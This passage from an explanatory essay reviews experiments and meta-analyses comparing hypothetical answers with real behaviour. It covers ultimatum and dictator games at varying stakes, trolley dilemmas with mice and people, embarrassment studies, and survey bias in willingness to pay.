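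Earlier experiments had mostly found that stakes made no difference to rejections, and this one would have found the same if it had stopped after the first round. In that round, responders rejected 3 of 14 unequal offers at the lowest stakes, 1 of 20 at the middle stakes and 4 of 15 at the highest. A single round produces few very unfair offers, because proposers expect responders to reject them. More than three quarters of the offers in the experiment were for at least 40%, and responders accept most of those whatever the stakes. Slonim and Roth simulated the experiment 500 times, assuming that stakes mattered as much as their full data suggested. The first round alone revealed the difference between the lowest and highest stakes in fewer than one in twenty simulations.

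To measure how people respond to unfair offers, researchers therefore have to get proposers to make some. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, did this in north-east India, with sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees. According to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth*, a later study of stakes, they told proposers in a message that the rational choice was the lowest possible offer above zero. Almost all proposers then offered less than 30% of the sum. Rejection rates fell towards zero as the stakes rose towards the largest sum, which was slightly more than an average year's income in the area.

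A day's wages were about 100 rupees, so rejecting an offer of a tenth of the smallest sum cost a responder roughly ten minutes' pay, and rejecting a tenth of the largest cost 20 days' pay. Someone who refuses the first offer and accepts the second may sincerely care about fairness but be willing to give up only so much money for it.

### Imaginary sums in Indonesia

Neither of those experiments had unpaid players, so they don't show whether a poll would have predicted the fall in rejections. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1999) provides a small test. Students at an Indonesian university played two rounds, each against a different person. Everyone played for 5,000 rupiah in the first round, and some groups then moved up to larger sums. The largest, 200,000 rupiah, was about three times what the average participant spent in a month. One group played both rounds with imaginary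 money.

| Group | Average offer, first round | Accepted, first round | Sum in second round | Average offer, second round | Accepted, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid, 29 pairs | 47% | 77% | 5,000 | 40% | 69% |
| Paid, 35 pairs | 43% | 85% | 40,000 | 45% | 91% |
| Paid, 37 pairs | 38% | 79% | 200,000 | 42% | 90% |
| Unpaid, 40 pairs | 36% | 47% | 200,000 | 40% | 55% |

The unpaid group greatly overstated how often people reject offers. With 200,000 rupiah at stake, 45% of unpaid responders rejected their offer, compared with about 10% of paid ones. Unpaid responders could reject an offer on principle without losing money, but this can't fully explain the gap, which was already large in the first round, when a rejection cost paid responders only a couple of thousand rupiah. The unpaid group's offers were also lower and more varied, which would have led to some extra rejections.

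The unpaid players did much better at predicting the effect of raising the stakes. When the sum grew fortyfold, average offers rose by 3.4 percentage points in the paid group and 3.3 points in the unpaid group. Acceptance rose by about 10 points in the paid group and 8 points in the unpaid group. With so few responders, the true difference between the two changes in acceptance could easily be 20 points in either direction, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the unpaid answers may have been roughly right about the effect of higher stakes, even though they were badly wrong about the share of people who would reject an offer.

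A 1995 experiment by Paul Straub and Keith Murnighan, cited by Slonim and Roth, provides a little more evidence that people take imaginary stakes into account in this game. Participants gave the lowest offer they would accept. The average stayed at about 20% of the total for sums between $10 and $100, which they had a small chance of receiving, and dropped below that for imaginary sums of $1,000 and $1 million. Holt and Laury's participants, by contrast, hardly reacted when imaginary prizes grew. Perhaps it is easier to predict that you would accept an insulting offer of $100,000 than how nervous a gamble would make you.

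### Do people give less when more is at stake?

Larney and colleagues combined 31 comparisons between smaller and larger real sums, covering 3,233 people. They looked only at proposers and dictators, so their results don't show whether stakes affect rejections. The share that proposers offered in ultimatum games differed by only 0.02 standard deviations between smaller and larger sums. Dictators gave a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger, by about 0.14 standard deviations. If dictators' gifts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the share fell by about three points.

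The difference between the games makes sense because larger sums make giving more expensive in both, but only ultimatum proposers also have more to lose from a rejection. For proposers, these two effects may roughly cancel out.

The average for dictators may also be small because most experimenters didn't raise the stakes very far. In a typical dictator comparison, the larger sum was $20 and was 4.5 times the smaller one. Larney and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

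$$d = -0.048 + 0.243 \log_{10}(k)$$

Here k is the number of times larger the high stakes were, and d is the fall in giving, in standard deviations. When the stakes are 100 times larger, d is 0.44, or about nine percentage points. The slope is uncertain, because it rests on 18 comparisons and is significant only with a test that assumes larger sums can't make people more generous. Even so, it is better evidence that concern for strangers grows more slowly than concern for oneself than the comparison of two groups in the £2 version of the button game. It also suggests that the gap widens gradually. Dictators with 100 times as much money give a smaller share of it, but still give many times more in total.

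### Dividing £1 and £5

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) provide the most detailed recent comparison of paid and unpaid dictators in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*. In 2021 they asked 1,195 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, to divide £1 with a stranger. They randomly assigned each participant to a group in which everyone was paid, one in ten was paid, or the money was hypothetical.

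People in all three groups gave away about 42% on average, with tiny differences between groups. The margin of error on the difference between paid and unpaid people was only about three percentage points, so this null result is much more informative than one from a small experiment.

Brañas-Garza and his co-authors found that unpaid answers were less scattered than paid ones, although they had expected the opposite because people with nothing at stake might answer carelessly. Unpaid people were about ten percentage points more likely than paid people to give between 40p and 60p, and about three points less likely to give away everything. When a question has no consequences, people can also simply pick the obviously fair answer, which here was half. Amir and colleagues, however, found that unpaid dictators' gifts were more spread out than paid ones.

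In June 2025, the team repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants.

| Payment | Average gift from £5 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid | £1.57 | 31% |
| One in ten paid | £2.12 | 42% |
| Hypothetical | £2.05 | 41% |

This time, real money made people more selfish. Those who were certain to be paid were about 20 percentage points more likely than the hypothetical group to give away £1 or less. Payment had close to no effect on giving when the sum was £1 but reduced it by about nine or ten percentage points when the sum was £5, a difference too large to put down to chance. Raising the sum from £1 to £5 cut real giving from about 42% to 31% but left hypothetical giving unchanged, so a researcher who relied on the unpaid answers would have concluded that stakes don't matter.

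The size of the effect is less certain. The line fitted by Larney and colleagues implies that a fivefold increase in stakes should reduce giving by only two or three percentage points, not 11. The two experiments took place four years apart, and in the first, people had already made choices about risk and about waiting for money. The £5 participants were on average 12 years older, but this probably doesn't explain their lower giving, because older people in these experiments tended to give more.

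The group in which one in ten people was paid behaved like the hypothetical group even with £5 at stake. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that a 10% chance of £5 is worth only 50p on average, too little for people to care about. If so, many experiments that count as incentivised may be close to polls. *Homo cooperans*, in which cooperating cost people less than three cents on average, may be one of them.

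### Did unpaid participants know they were unpaid?

A reviewer suggested that another reason payment might make little difference is that people in the hypothetical group may not have realised the money was hypothetical. In July 2025, Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave 299 new people the £5 game with one of three sets of instructions, none of which offered real payment for the choice. Before deciding, participants estimated the chance that they or the other person would receive real money from the task.

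| Instructions | Average estimated chance of payment | Expected no payment | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" dividing the money | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% | £1.64 |
| "Unfortunately", the money is not real | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

Most people who read the word "hypothetical" thought there was some chance of real money. Of the 299, 295 passed an attention check, so inattention alone doesn't explain this. Prolific users are accustomed to being paid for studies, and some may have suspected a surprise bonus. Being asked how likely real money was may also have suggested to them that it was possible.

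In any comparison between paid and hypothetical choices, if some people in the hypothetical group believe the money may be real, the two groups are more alike than the researchers intended, and the experiment will tend to underestimate hypothetical bias. The gifts partly fit this explanation. People who read that the money wasn't real gave significantly more, by 39p, than those who read that it was hypothetical.

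The data don't support the paper's stronger claim that people behaved exactly as their beliefs about payment would predict. Only 18 people were certain of being paid, and they gave less on average than the others, but the difference was not significant. The "hypothetical" group also gave different amounts in the two experiments, £2.05 in June and £1.64 in July, a gap nearly as large as the effect of real payment. Asking about payment just before the decision may have made people think harder about the money. If one extra question can change gifts by 40p, the wording and order of a survey may matter about as much as whether it pays.

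Nobody who answered the button poll thought they might really die. In that respect, the poll was more hypothetical than many of the "hypothetical" conditions in these experiments, so a small gap between paid and unpaid groups in the laboratory is weak evidence that people would do what they said in the poll.

### Fairness, generosity and danger

Some responders gave up real money for a principle, in a few cases more than half a week's wages. So at least some people who press blue in a poll may still press it when they have something to lose. But responders were less willing to give up money as the amount rose, and in India almost none did so once the sum reached a year's income. If people treat their lives as they treat large sums of money, this supports the sceptics.

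However, neither responders nor dictators take any risk. A responder who rejects £2 knows that it will cost exactly £2, and a dictator knows how much they are giving away. Blue voters don't know in advance what they will lose, because that depends on what other people do.

Proposers seem more like voters in the button puzzle, because the risk they face depends on another person. But a larger offer is less likely to be rejected, so a proposer's generous choice is usually also the safer one. When the stakes rise, fear gives a proposer a reason to offer more. It gives a voter a reason to press red, because blue, the generous choice, is the dangerous one. So the finding that ultimatum offers hardly change with the stakes is not evidence that blue's share would hold steady too.

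The money in these games is a windfall, as it was in the paid button game, and people are less willing to give away money they have worked for. Larney and colleagues therefore left out experiments in which people had earned the sum they were dividing.

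## Moral dilemmas and courage: saying and doing compared

In the ultimatum and dictator games, only money is at stake. Psychologists have also compared what people say and do when the stakes are physical pain, harm to animals or public embarrassment.

### Keeping money or sparing someone pain

In an experiment that FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) report in *What we say and what we do*, 20 people in Cambridge each received a £20 note and made 20 decisions about another volunteer's pain. In each decision they could spend up to £1. Spending the full pound cancelled an electric shock, spending less weakened it, and spending nothing left it at full strength. They had met the volunteer and felt a mild sample shock themselves, and they watched each shock on video. At the end, a random draw multiplied the money they had kept by up to ten. (The volunteer was working for the researchers and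 the videos were recordings, but the researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up.)

Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep an average of £1.53 of the £20. The people with real money kept an average of £12.52, and all of them kept something. The researchers had also asked 88 people to predict how the two versions would differ, and 74% expected people to keep less when the shocks and money were real.

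This gap is much larger than the one between paid and unpaid dictators, but the lack of real stakes doesn't explain all of it. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The published average and spread exactly match what we would get if 24 people had chosen to spend everything and two to keep everything. The people with real money could spend part of it, and they spent about 37p of each pound. Someone who wanted to do that might well have answered "spend it" if the only alternative was to keep all the money.

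FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested three more hypothetical versions. In the first, people read a fuller description of the choice. In the second, they worked through all 20 decisions on a computer. In the third, 15 people also met the volunteer and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money with each step towards realism, and those in the third version kept almost exactly as much as people with real money. That group was small, so a true difference of about £3 in either direction is still plausible. Even so, most of the £11 gap seems to have come from how the researchers presented the choice, and little from whether anyone would really be paid or hurt.

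### Trolley problems with mice

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested a version with live mice in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Each of 192 students entered a room with two cages connected to a shock machine. When a 20-second timer ran out, five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse in the other cage. The mice were in no danger, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students read a description of the same choice and said whether they would press the button.

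Of the students who imagined the choice, 34% said they would leave the button alone, compared with 16% of those who faced the cages. Most students pressed it, as the hypothetical answers suggested, but those answers overstated the share who would refuse by a factor of two. Many students in the real version were suspicious. On average they put the chance that no mouse would be shocked at 55%, but the results were much the same when the researchers took suspicion into account. The students were also very uncomfortable, averaging 5.3 on a seven-point scale.

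One or two weeks earlier, the students at the cages had read ten dilemmas and rated, on a five-point scale, how morally appropriate it was to sacrifice one person to save several. The experiment therefore also tests whether hypothetical answers predict who will press the button. Among students who only imagined the mice, each extra point more than doubled the odds of saying they would press it. Among students at the cages, each extra point raised the odds of pressing it by about a third, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour.

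Their data don't justify such a strong conclusion. The published figures imply that each extra rating point could plausibly have multiplied the odds at the cages by anything from 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes the 2.1 found among students who only imagined the mice, so the experiment doesn't show that the ratings predicted real choices any worse than imaginary ones. A further analysis favoured "no link" over "some link" by 5.6 to 1, but its starting assumption allowed for enormous effects. If we assume instead that an extra point would probably no more than double or halve the odds, that ratio falls below 2 to 1. Evans and Brandt (2019) re-analysed the experiment and concluded that hypothetical preferences do correspond to real behaviour, though imperfectly.

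The ratings did predict how students felt. Those who had approved more of sacrificing one to save several felt less uncomfortable and had fewer doubts about their decision. If they pressed the button, they also pressed it sooner.

Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, object that trolley problems are meant for comparing cases, not for predicting what anyone will do. People reliably approve of diverting the trolley with a switch but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it, and researchers want to explain why. That difference is a treatment effect, and it could be real even if people's answers to each case poorly predicted what they would do.

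But contrasts between cases can also change when a situation becomes real. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had made such comparisons before the mouse experiment. One of their earlier papers, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), asked whether someone in a small game show should press a button in a trolley-like dilemma. When the show was real, more people thought a player should press it than thought an audience member should, but the difference reversed when people only imagined the show. These were judgments about what someone else should do, so they don't show that the effect on behaviour would also reverse.

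### Shocking people, and destroying their pay

Bostyn and a larger team later tested a version with human recipients. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Each participant faced three people with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom were about to receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could do nothing, or walk up to the third person and press a button on their shoulder to redirect the shock to them. The shocks were real, but all three recipients were working with the researchers.

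Two weeks earlier, the same participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas, including a trolley problem and one about a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Their answers "moderately" predicted what they did in the laboratory, according to the paper's abstract. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". This experiment is better evidence of a link than the mouse experiment, because it had four times as many participants and real people felt the pain.

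Each participant then watched the shocks and made the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more equally. Bostyn writes that participants' first decisions did not predict their second. Both can be true if, for example, about four in five people chose the more popular option each time, since about a third would then switch even if the two choices were unrelated. A person's real choice can therefore poorly predict their next one, even a few minutes later, so we shouldn't expect a questionnaire completed two weeks earlier to do much better.

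The reasons people gave help explain why. Some wanted to reduce the total amount of pain or refused to cause any, as philosophers would expect. Others thought that the pair would suffer less because they had each other, or preferred to leave the outcome to fate. The written dilemmas gave them little reason to think about who was sitting alone or whose turn it was.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested hypothetical answers over a much longer period. In the "payoff-trolley game", the tracks hold bags of money instead of people, and each bag is another participant's $1 bonus. Players saw 15 scenarios with different numbers of bags on the main track and the side track. In each, they could do nothing, which would destroy the bags on the main track, or pull a lever to destroy those on the side track. Dickinson then drew a scenario and a group of participants at random,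 and one member's choice determined which of the others lost their bonuses.

The 301 players had answered six ordinary life-and-death trolley problems four or five years earlier. Dickinson classed people as utilitarian if they always chose the smaller loss. Those who were utilitarian in the hypothetical problems were 13 percentage points more likely to be utilitarian when bonuses were at stake, a difference that chance does not plausibly explain. People who had failed to pull the lever when it would have saved more lives were 18 points more likely to make a similar choice in the paid game, but only 14 of the 301 players made that choice in the paid game, so the estimate is fragile. The other three comparisons pointed in the same direction, but none was clearly distinguishable from chance.

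It is impressive that the answers predicted anything after so long, but the game was an easy test. Players' own bonuses were safe when they decided, so they had no selfish reason to abandon their principles. Most didn't find the choices difficult either. In the six scenarios with unequal numbers of bags and at least one bag on each track, 261 of the 301 players always destroyed the smaller number.

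Hypothetical answers may be a less reliable guide to what kind of person makes each choice. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone stops to check a tempting wrong answer, were less likely to be utilitarian in the hypothetical problems but more likely to be utilitarian in the paid game. In the mouse experiment, students with more psychopathic traits approved more of sacrificing one person to save several, but weren't detectably more likely to press the button. The link between psychopathic traits and trolley answers, which some psychologists have taken as a sign that people who favour the greater good lack empathy, may have more to do with how people answer questionnaires.

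### The illusion of courage

It is hard to say which answer to a moral dilemma is the brave one, but easier with a performance that nearly everyone finds embarrassing. In two experiments in *The illusion of courage in social predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, 2005), students in a large lecture class could earn $5 by miming something, such as a blender or a willow tree, or by dancing alone to Rick James's "Super Freak". Half knew that the researchers might call them to the front if they agreed. The other half knew that they wouldn't have to perform and said what they would do if the offer were real. *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2012) describes similar experiments with a payment of $2.

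| Performance | Said they would | Agreed when it was real | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mime for $5 | 31% | 15% | No |
| Dance for $5 | 31% | 8% | No |
| Dance for $2 | 33% | 3% | No |
| Tell a funny story for $2 | 33% | 13% | Yes |

Students in the lecture class wrote their answers on paper, and because the researchers would call up only some of those who agreed, no one would notice who had declined. The students also named the lowest payment they would accept for dancing. The average was about $21 when the dance was hypothetical and $53 when it was real.

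The funny-story experiment is the only one of the four that followed individuals. Thirty students decided whether to tell a story to their class five days later, and ten said yes. When the day came, the researchers asked again, and four agreed, all of whom had said yes the first time. As in the invented example of the icy roof, the first answers greatly overstated how many people would go through with it but still helped identify who would.

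Those first answers weren't strictly hypothetical, because the researchers had told the students that anyone who said yes would have to speak. Six of the ten still backed out when the researchers gave them the chance. This suggests that an answer with real consequences can still be inaccurate if the frightening part is days away.

Asking people what others would do, which pollsters sometimes do to avoid self-flattery, didn't produce accurate predictions here. Students who only imagined the mime guessed that 43% of those facing a real one would agree, and even students facing it themselves guessed 39%, but only 15% did. Van Boven and his co-authors think people start from how they would react themselves and then assume that others are less easily embarrassed. In the climate game played in 125 countries, by contrast, people underestimated how many others would cooperate.

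### Answering while afraid

Van Boven and colleagues attribute this to an "empathy gap", in which calm people underestimate how much a strong emotion will affect their choices. If they are right, making people emotional before they answer should make their predictions more accurate. To test this, they showed some students an 82-second clip from the horror film *The Shining* before asking them, hypothetically, whether they would dance for $2. Others saw a clip from *Cry Freedom* that reliably makes people angry.

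| | Would dance for $2 | Average lowest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary dance, no film | 33% | $8.68 |
| Imaginary dance, after a frightening or angering film | 12% | $17.01 |
| Real dance | 3% | $33.34 |

The films closed about two thirds of the gap in willingness. They doubled the payment people wanted, but people facing a real dance wanted twice as much as those who had seen the films. In the funny-story experiment, only two of 31 students volunteered after seeing the frightening clip, and neither went through with it.

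Exercise had the opposite effect. The researchers approached about 60 people at a university gym, and 48 agreed to answer a survey that asked whether they would dance in front of an audience for $5. Of those about to exercise, 50% said they would, compared with 79% of those who had just finished. Nobody danced, so we don't know which group's predictions were more accurate. But exercise tends to reduce anxiety, and the researchers suspect that it made the predictions less accurate.

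Fear might make people say no to everything. To check this, the researchers asked another 82 students whether they would dance for $5 and whether they would do a tedious transcription job for the same money. Some were asked before the frightening clip and others after it. Of those asked after the clip, 12% said they would dance, compared with 28% of those asked before, a difference that could just about be chance. The clip did not affect willingness to transcribe in the same way, which supports the idea that it specifically helped people imagine being embarrassed.

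Frightening everyone before a poll would be a mistake, though. The films made answers more accurate because people had overestimated their courage and the films lowered their estimates. If people had underestimated their courage, lowering their estimates further would have increased the error.

### When people do better than they said

People sometimes underestimate themselves. In an experiment Steven Sherman published in 1980, more people agreed to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone than had predicted they would. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that singing to an unseen caller is less embarrassing than performing for classmates, and that people respond differently to a request for a favour than to an offer of money.

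Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould found in 2011 that students underestimated their own honesty, whereas people in the shock experiment had overestimated their decency. Some students took a maths test on a computer that, because of a supposed glitch, would show them the answers if they pressed a key. Others read about the situation and predicted how much they would cheat. The students who took the test cheated less than the others predicted. They also showed stronger physical signs of emotion, which the researchers thought had kept them from cheating.

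A more recent comparison shows how much it matters whether a question asks for a moral judgment or a choice. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) studied a German programme that helps poor households replace old fridges. To encourage people to take part, officials could send a letter about what they would lose by staying out or place a reminder inside the fridge. They could use one method for everyone or, as an experiment, assign households to the two methods at random.

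| Question | Favoured the experiment |
|---|---|
| Which option is morally most appropriate? | 39% |
| Which should a policymaker choose? | 69% |
| Which would you choose? | 61% |
| Real choice by members of the public | 72% |
| Real choice by policy experts | 67% |

In the real version, 500 members of the public and 75 experts each voted on what should happen to 200 actual households, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly drawn vote. Different people answered the hypothetical questions. A poll about morality would have suggested that most people opposed the experiment, but a large majority chose it.

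Most of that error came from asking the wrong question, since support rose from 39% to 61% when people were asked what they would choose. The further rise to 72% when the choice was real could be chance, because only about 65 people answered each hypothetical question about the fridges. The real voters also had an extra reason to want the experiment, because they might later earn money by predicting its results. But support didn't clearly depend on whether they had a 10% or 90% chance of being invited to predict, so the money probably wasn't the main reason they supported it.

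This distinction also matters for the mouse experiment. Its ten written dilemmas measured how morally appropriate people found a sacrifice, while the mouse dilemma measured what they would do. Some people will take an action they disapprove of, which doesn't mean they mispredicted their behavior.

### Does the error have a consistent direction?

In four experiments, people were much more willing to perform in front of an audience for money when the performance was imaginary or days away than when it was real and immediate. The number willing fell by between half and nine tenths. One group of researchers ran all four experiments with American students and tested only paid performances, so other kinds of embarrassment might give different results.

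People's real moral choices don't differ from their hypothetical ones in a consistent direction. People kept more money at a stranger's expense than they had said they would, but they cheated less. They were also more willing to harm one mouse to spare five, which some people consider better behaviour and others worse. So we can't correct a moral poll by assuming that people are always more selfish than they claim.

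In real situations, people may give more weight to whatever they can see or feel at the time, such as a £20 note, a waiting audience or the discomfort of cheating. But this rule is hard to apply before the results are known. For example, according to a leading theory of moral judgment, emotion makes people refuse to harm one individual to help several. If so, students facing live mice should have refused more often than those who imagined them, but they refused about half as often.

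The button puzzle resembles both kinds of experiment. Pressing blue is frightening, like performing in public, and the dance for $2 shows that about nine in ten apparent volunteers can drop out when something frightening becomes real. About the same proportion of blue voters would have to switch for red to get 90%. But students who refused to dance let nobody down and gave up only $2, while someone who presses red may be abandoning people who pressed blue. Guilt could keep some voters on blue, just as discomfort apparently kept some students from cheating.

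## Surveys of what people would pay or accept, checked against real transactions

Governments and companies often need to value things that have no price, such as a cleaner river or a product that doesn't exist yet. They survey people about their willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give to get something, or their willingness to accept, which is the least a person would take to give it up or bear a risk. Large sums can depend on the answers. Economists have tested such surveys against real payments since 1972, although *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*, an Ohio State University news article (Crane, 2018), says interest in hypothetical bias began with the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a figure on the cost of the clean-up.

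Researchers usually test these surveys by offering the same thing hypothetically to one group and for real money to another. Suppose 100 people say they would give an average of $12 to restore a wetland, and another 100, asked for cash on the spot, give an average of $8. The ratio of stated to actual payment is 1.5, so someone who had only the survey could estimate the average real payment by dividing by 1.5. But the ratio doesn't show how well the survey predicts what each person would pay. It would be 1.5 if everyone exaggerated by half, and the survey would then rank people perfectly. It would also be 1.5 if everyone said $12 but only two thirds would pay it and the rest would pay nothing, and the answers would then be no help in identifying the donors.

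### Cheques for goose permits

In 1978 nearly 14,000 hunters held permits to shoot one goose each in the Horicon Zone of Wisconsin during the first half of October. Bishop and Heberlein (1979), in *Measuring Values of Extramarket Goods*, mailed real cheques for $1 to $200 to 237 of them. Each hunter had to send back either the cheque or the permit. Someone who keeps a $50 cheque values the permit at $50 or less, so researchers can use the share of hunters who sell at each amount to estimate the average value of a permit to its owner. Another 353 hunters answered questions about imaginary offers.

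| Method | Average value of a permit |
|---|---|
| Real cheques | $63 |
| Hypothetical willingness to accept | $101 |
| Hypothetical willingness to pay | $21 |
| Estimates from travel costs | $11 to $45 |

The first two rows are a direct test of willingness to accept. Hunters overstated their minimum selling price by a factor of 1.6.

Nobody had to buy a permit with real money, so Bishop and Heberlein's data don't establish their conclusion that hypothetical willingness to pay was biased too, in the opposite direction. People tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, even when the money is real, so $21 may be close to what these hunters would have paid.

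The last row comes from a third group of 300 hunters, whose travel expenses Bishop and Heberlein treated as the price of a hunting trip. The estimate was $11 if the hunters' time was worth nothing and $45 if an hour was worth half the median hourly income. Although these figures are based on what people did, the $11 estimate was further from the cheque result than the hypothetical selling price was, and a middle estimate of $28 was only slightly closer than that price. Revealed preferences can also be misleading when researchers have to guess what people thought they were paying.

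The students who put a price on dancing to "Super Freak" made the opposite error from the hunters, asking for much less when the dance was imaginary than when it was real. A likely explanation is that hunters gave up no money by turning down an imaginary cheque, so they could easily hold out for more, while students settled for less because they felt no embarrassment when they agreed to an imaginary dance. A question about how much someone would want for risking their life leaves out both the money and the fear, so it is hard to say in advance whether the answer will be too high or too low.

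### Why the averages disagree

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies of willingness to pay, partly in response to a 2001 meta-analysis by John List and Craig Gallet, who had found that people overstate values about threefold. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) used a much larger collection that included unpublished work. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) updated the earlier datasets and used a different statistical model.

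| Meta-analysis | Studies | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet, 2001 | 29 | About 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2005 | 28 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu, 2018 | 131 | About 2 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues, 2020 | 87 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

The mean is much higher than the median because a few ratios are very large. The 83 ratios collected by Murphy and colleagues ranged from 0.76 to 25. Replacing a typical ratio of 1.35 with one of 25 adds almost 0.3 to the mean and leaves the median where it was. Averaging ratios also exaggerates overstatement. If one survey doubles the real value and another halves it, the errors are proportionally equal, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. In the typical survey, people overstate by about 40%, so "people say they'd pay two or three times as much" describes it poorly. Some surveys are much less accurate, though, since about a tenth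 of the ratios collected by Atozou and colleagues were close to 4 or higher.

The choice of studies also matters. List and Gallet included willingness to accept, but had only eight such comparisons. Two came from a single 1987 study, and their ratios were at least 17 times the average of the others. That study used an open question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones, so the change of method may partly explain the huge ratios. Murphy and colleagues left out willingness to accept and required the same method for hypothetical and real values. Penn and Hu later collected 86 comparisons from 21 studies for *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (2021). They concluded that these questions' reputation for extreme bias seemed to come from one study. Most of the comparisons showed no bias or a less severe one, so the goose permits' ratio of 1.6 looks fairly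 ordinary.

The pooled medians also understate the bias somewhat, because they include surveys in which researchers had already tried to correct it. Among the comparisons without a correction in Atozou and colleagues' data, the median was 1.58 and the mean 2.52.

Murphy and colleagues found that people exaggerate more when the sums are larger. In their simplest model, a stated value of about $7 corresponds to a real one of about $4, and a stated $27 to a real $10. Part of this pattern could be an artefact. If a survey's average comes out too high by chance, it will have both a high stated value and a high ratio, even if the size of the sum has no effect on how people answer. (They also write that the ratio is close to one for a stated $10. Their simplest model gives about two, so that figure must depend on what else they included, and they warn that their results are sensitive to such choices.)

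The meta-analyses also disagree about what makes people exaggerate. If people overstate to feel good about themselves, they should do it more for public goods, such as wildlife protection, than for things they would own. List and Gallet, Murphy and colleagues in some of their models, and Penn and Hu found that pattern, but a 2017 meta-analysis found the reverse. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the medians were almost identical, at 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones. The experiment that compared a wildlife campaign with a voucher supported the self-flattery explanation, but self-flattery clearly isn't the only thing pushing stated values up.

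There is less evidence about individuals, because most of these studies put different people in the hypothetical and real groups. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi's 2014 addendum to the 2005 meta-analysis found that the standard deviation of real values was typically about 0.6 times that of hypothetical ones. Exaggeration alone could produce a similar ratio. If everyone stated 1.5 times their real value, the ratio would be 0.67. The studies in which people exaggerated most on average also tended to have the most extra spread, so much of that spread may come from exaggeration rather than careless answering.

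Hu, who co-wrote the 2018 meta-analysis, also objects in Crane's article that the "real" payments mostly come from experiments, such as one in a classroom set up as a shop, where people may know that someone is watching. If that makes them spend more than they would in an ordinary shop, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### Fields in which surveys do well, or err the other way

Most of those studies asked people to state a value. In 2021, Haghani and colleagues reviewed choice experiments, which instead ask people to choose between options. The experiments covered health and transport as well as consumer goods and the environment.

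| Field | Articles | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 7 found little or no bias |
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Consumer goods | 18 | 11 found strong evidence of bias |
| Transport | 14 | 12 found bias, often an understatement |

The health studies mostly compared surveys with real decisions, such as which alcoholism drugs doctors prescribed or whether patients accepted a vaccine. All ten followed the same people from the survey to the decision, so they also show how well survey answers predict individual choices. The surveys were generally good at identifying the people who went on to accept a treatment, but less good at identifying those who declined. Patients and doctors have often faced similar choices before, which should help them predict their own decisions. But people who remember their survey answers may also try to act consistently with them. Studies that use separate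 groups for the survey and the real decision avoid that problem.

In transport surveys, people often understated what they would pay. American drivers who could pay a toll to avoid congestion valued their time substantially more than survey answers implied. Real roads differ from surveys in many ways, but a 2019 laboratory experiment removed most of those differences by giving people identical choices about unexpected waiting, either imaginary or real. When the wait was imaginary, people valued avoiding it at 70% of what they did when it was real. Perhaps people answering a questionnaire underestimate how annoying it is to wait, much as the students underestimated how embarrassing it would be to dance.

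For ordinary consumer goods the error may be small. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, by Schmidt and Bijmolt, pooled 77 studies, and Haghani and colleagues put its ratio of stated to real willingness to pay at about 1.2. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that indirect methods, in which researchers work out a value from people's choices, overstated willingness to pay more than direct questions did. Murphy and colleagues and Penn and Hu, however, had found that choice-based questions reduce the bias.

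A poll can also make people look worse than they are. Bishop and Heberlein describe a study from the early 1930s in which a Chinese guest visited 251 American hotels, restaurants and other establishments, and only one refused service. The sociologist Richard La Piere later wrote to all of them to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 91% said no and one said yes. The poll greatly overstated how many would refuse, although the people who answered the letters may not have been the ones at the front desk.

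### Small risks of death

Governments also use surveys to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Researchers typically ask people what they would pay for a safety measure that lowers their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $50, 100,000 people would together pay $5 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call that figure the value of a statistical life.

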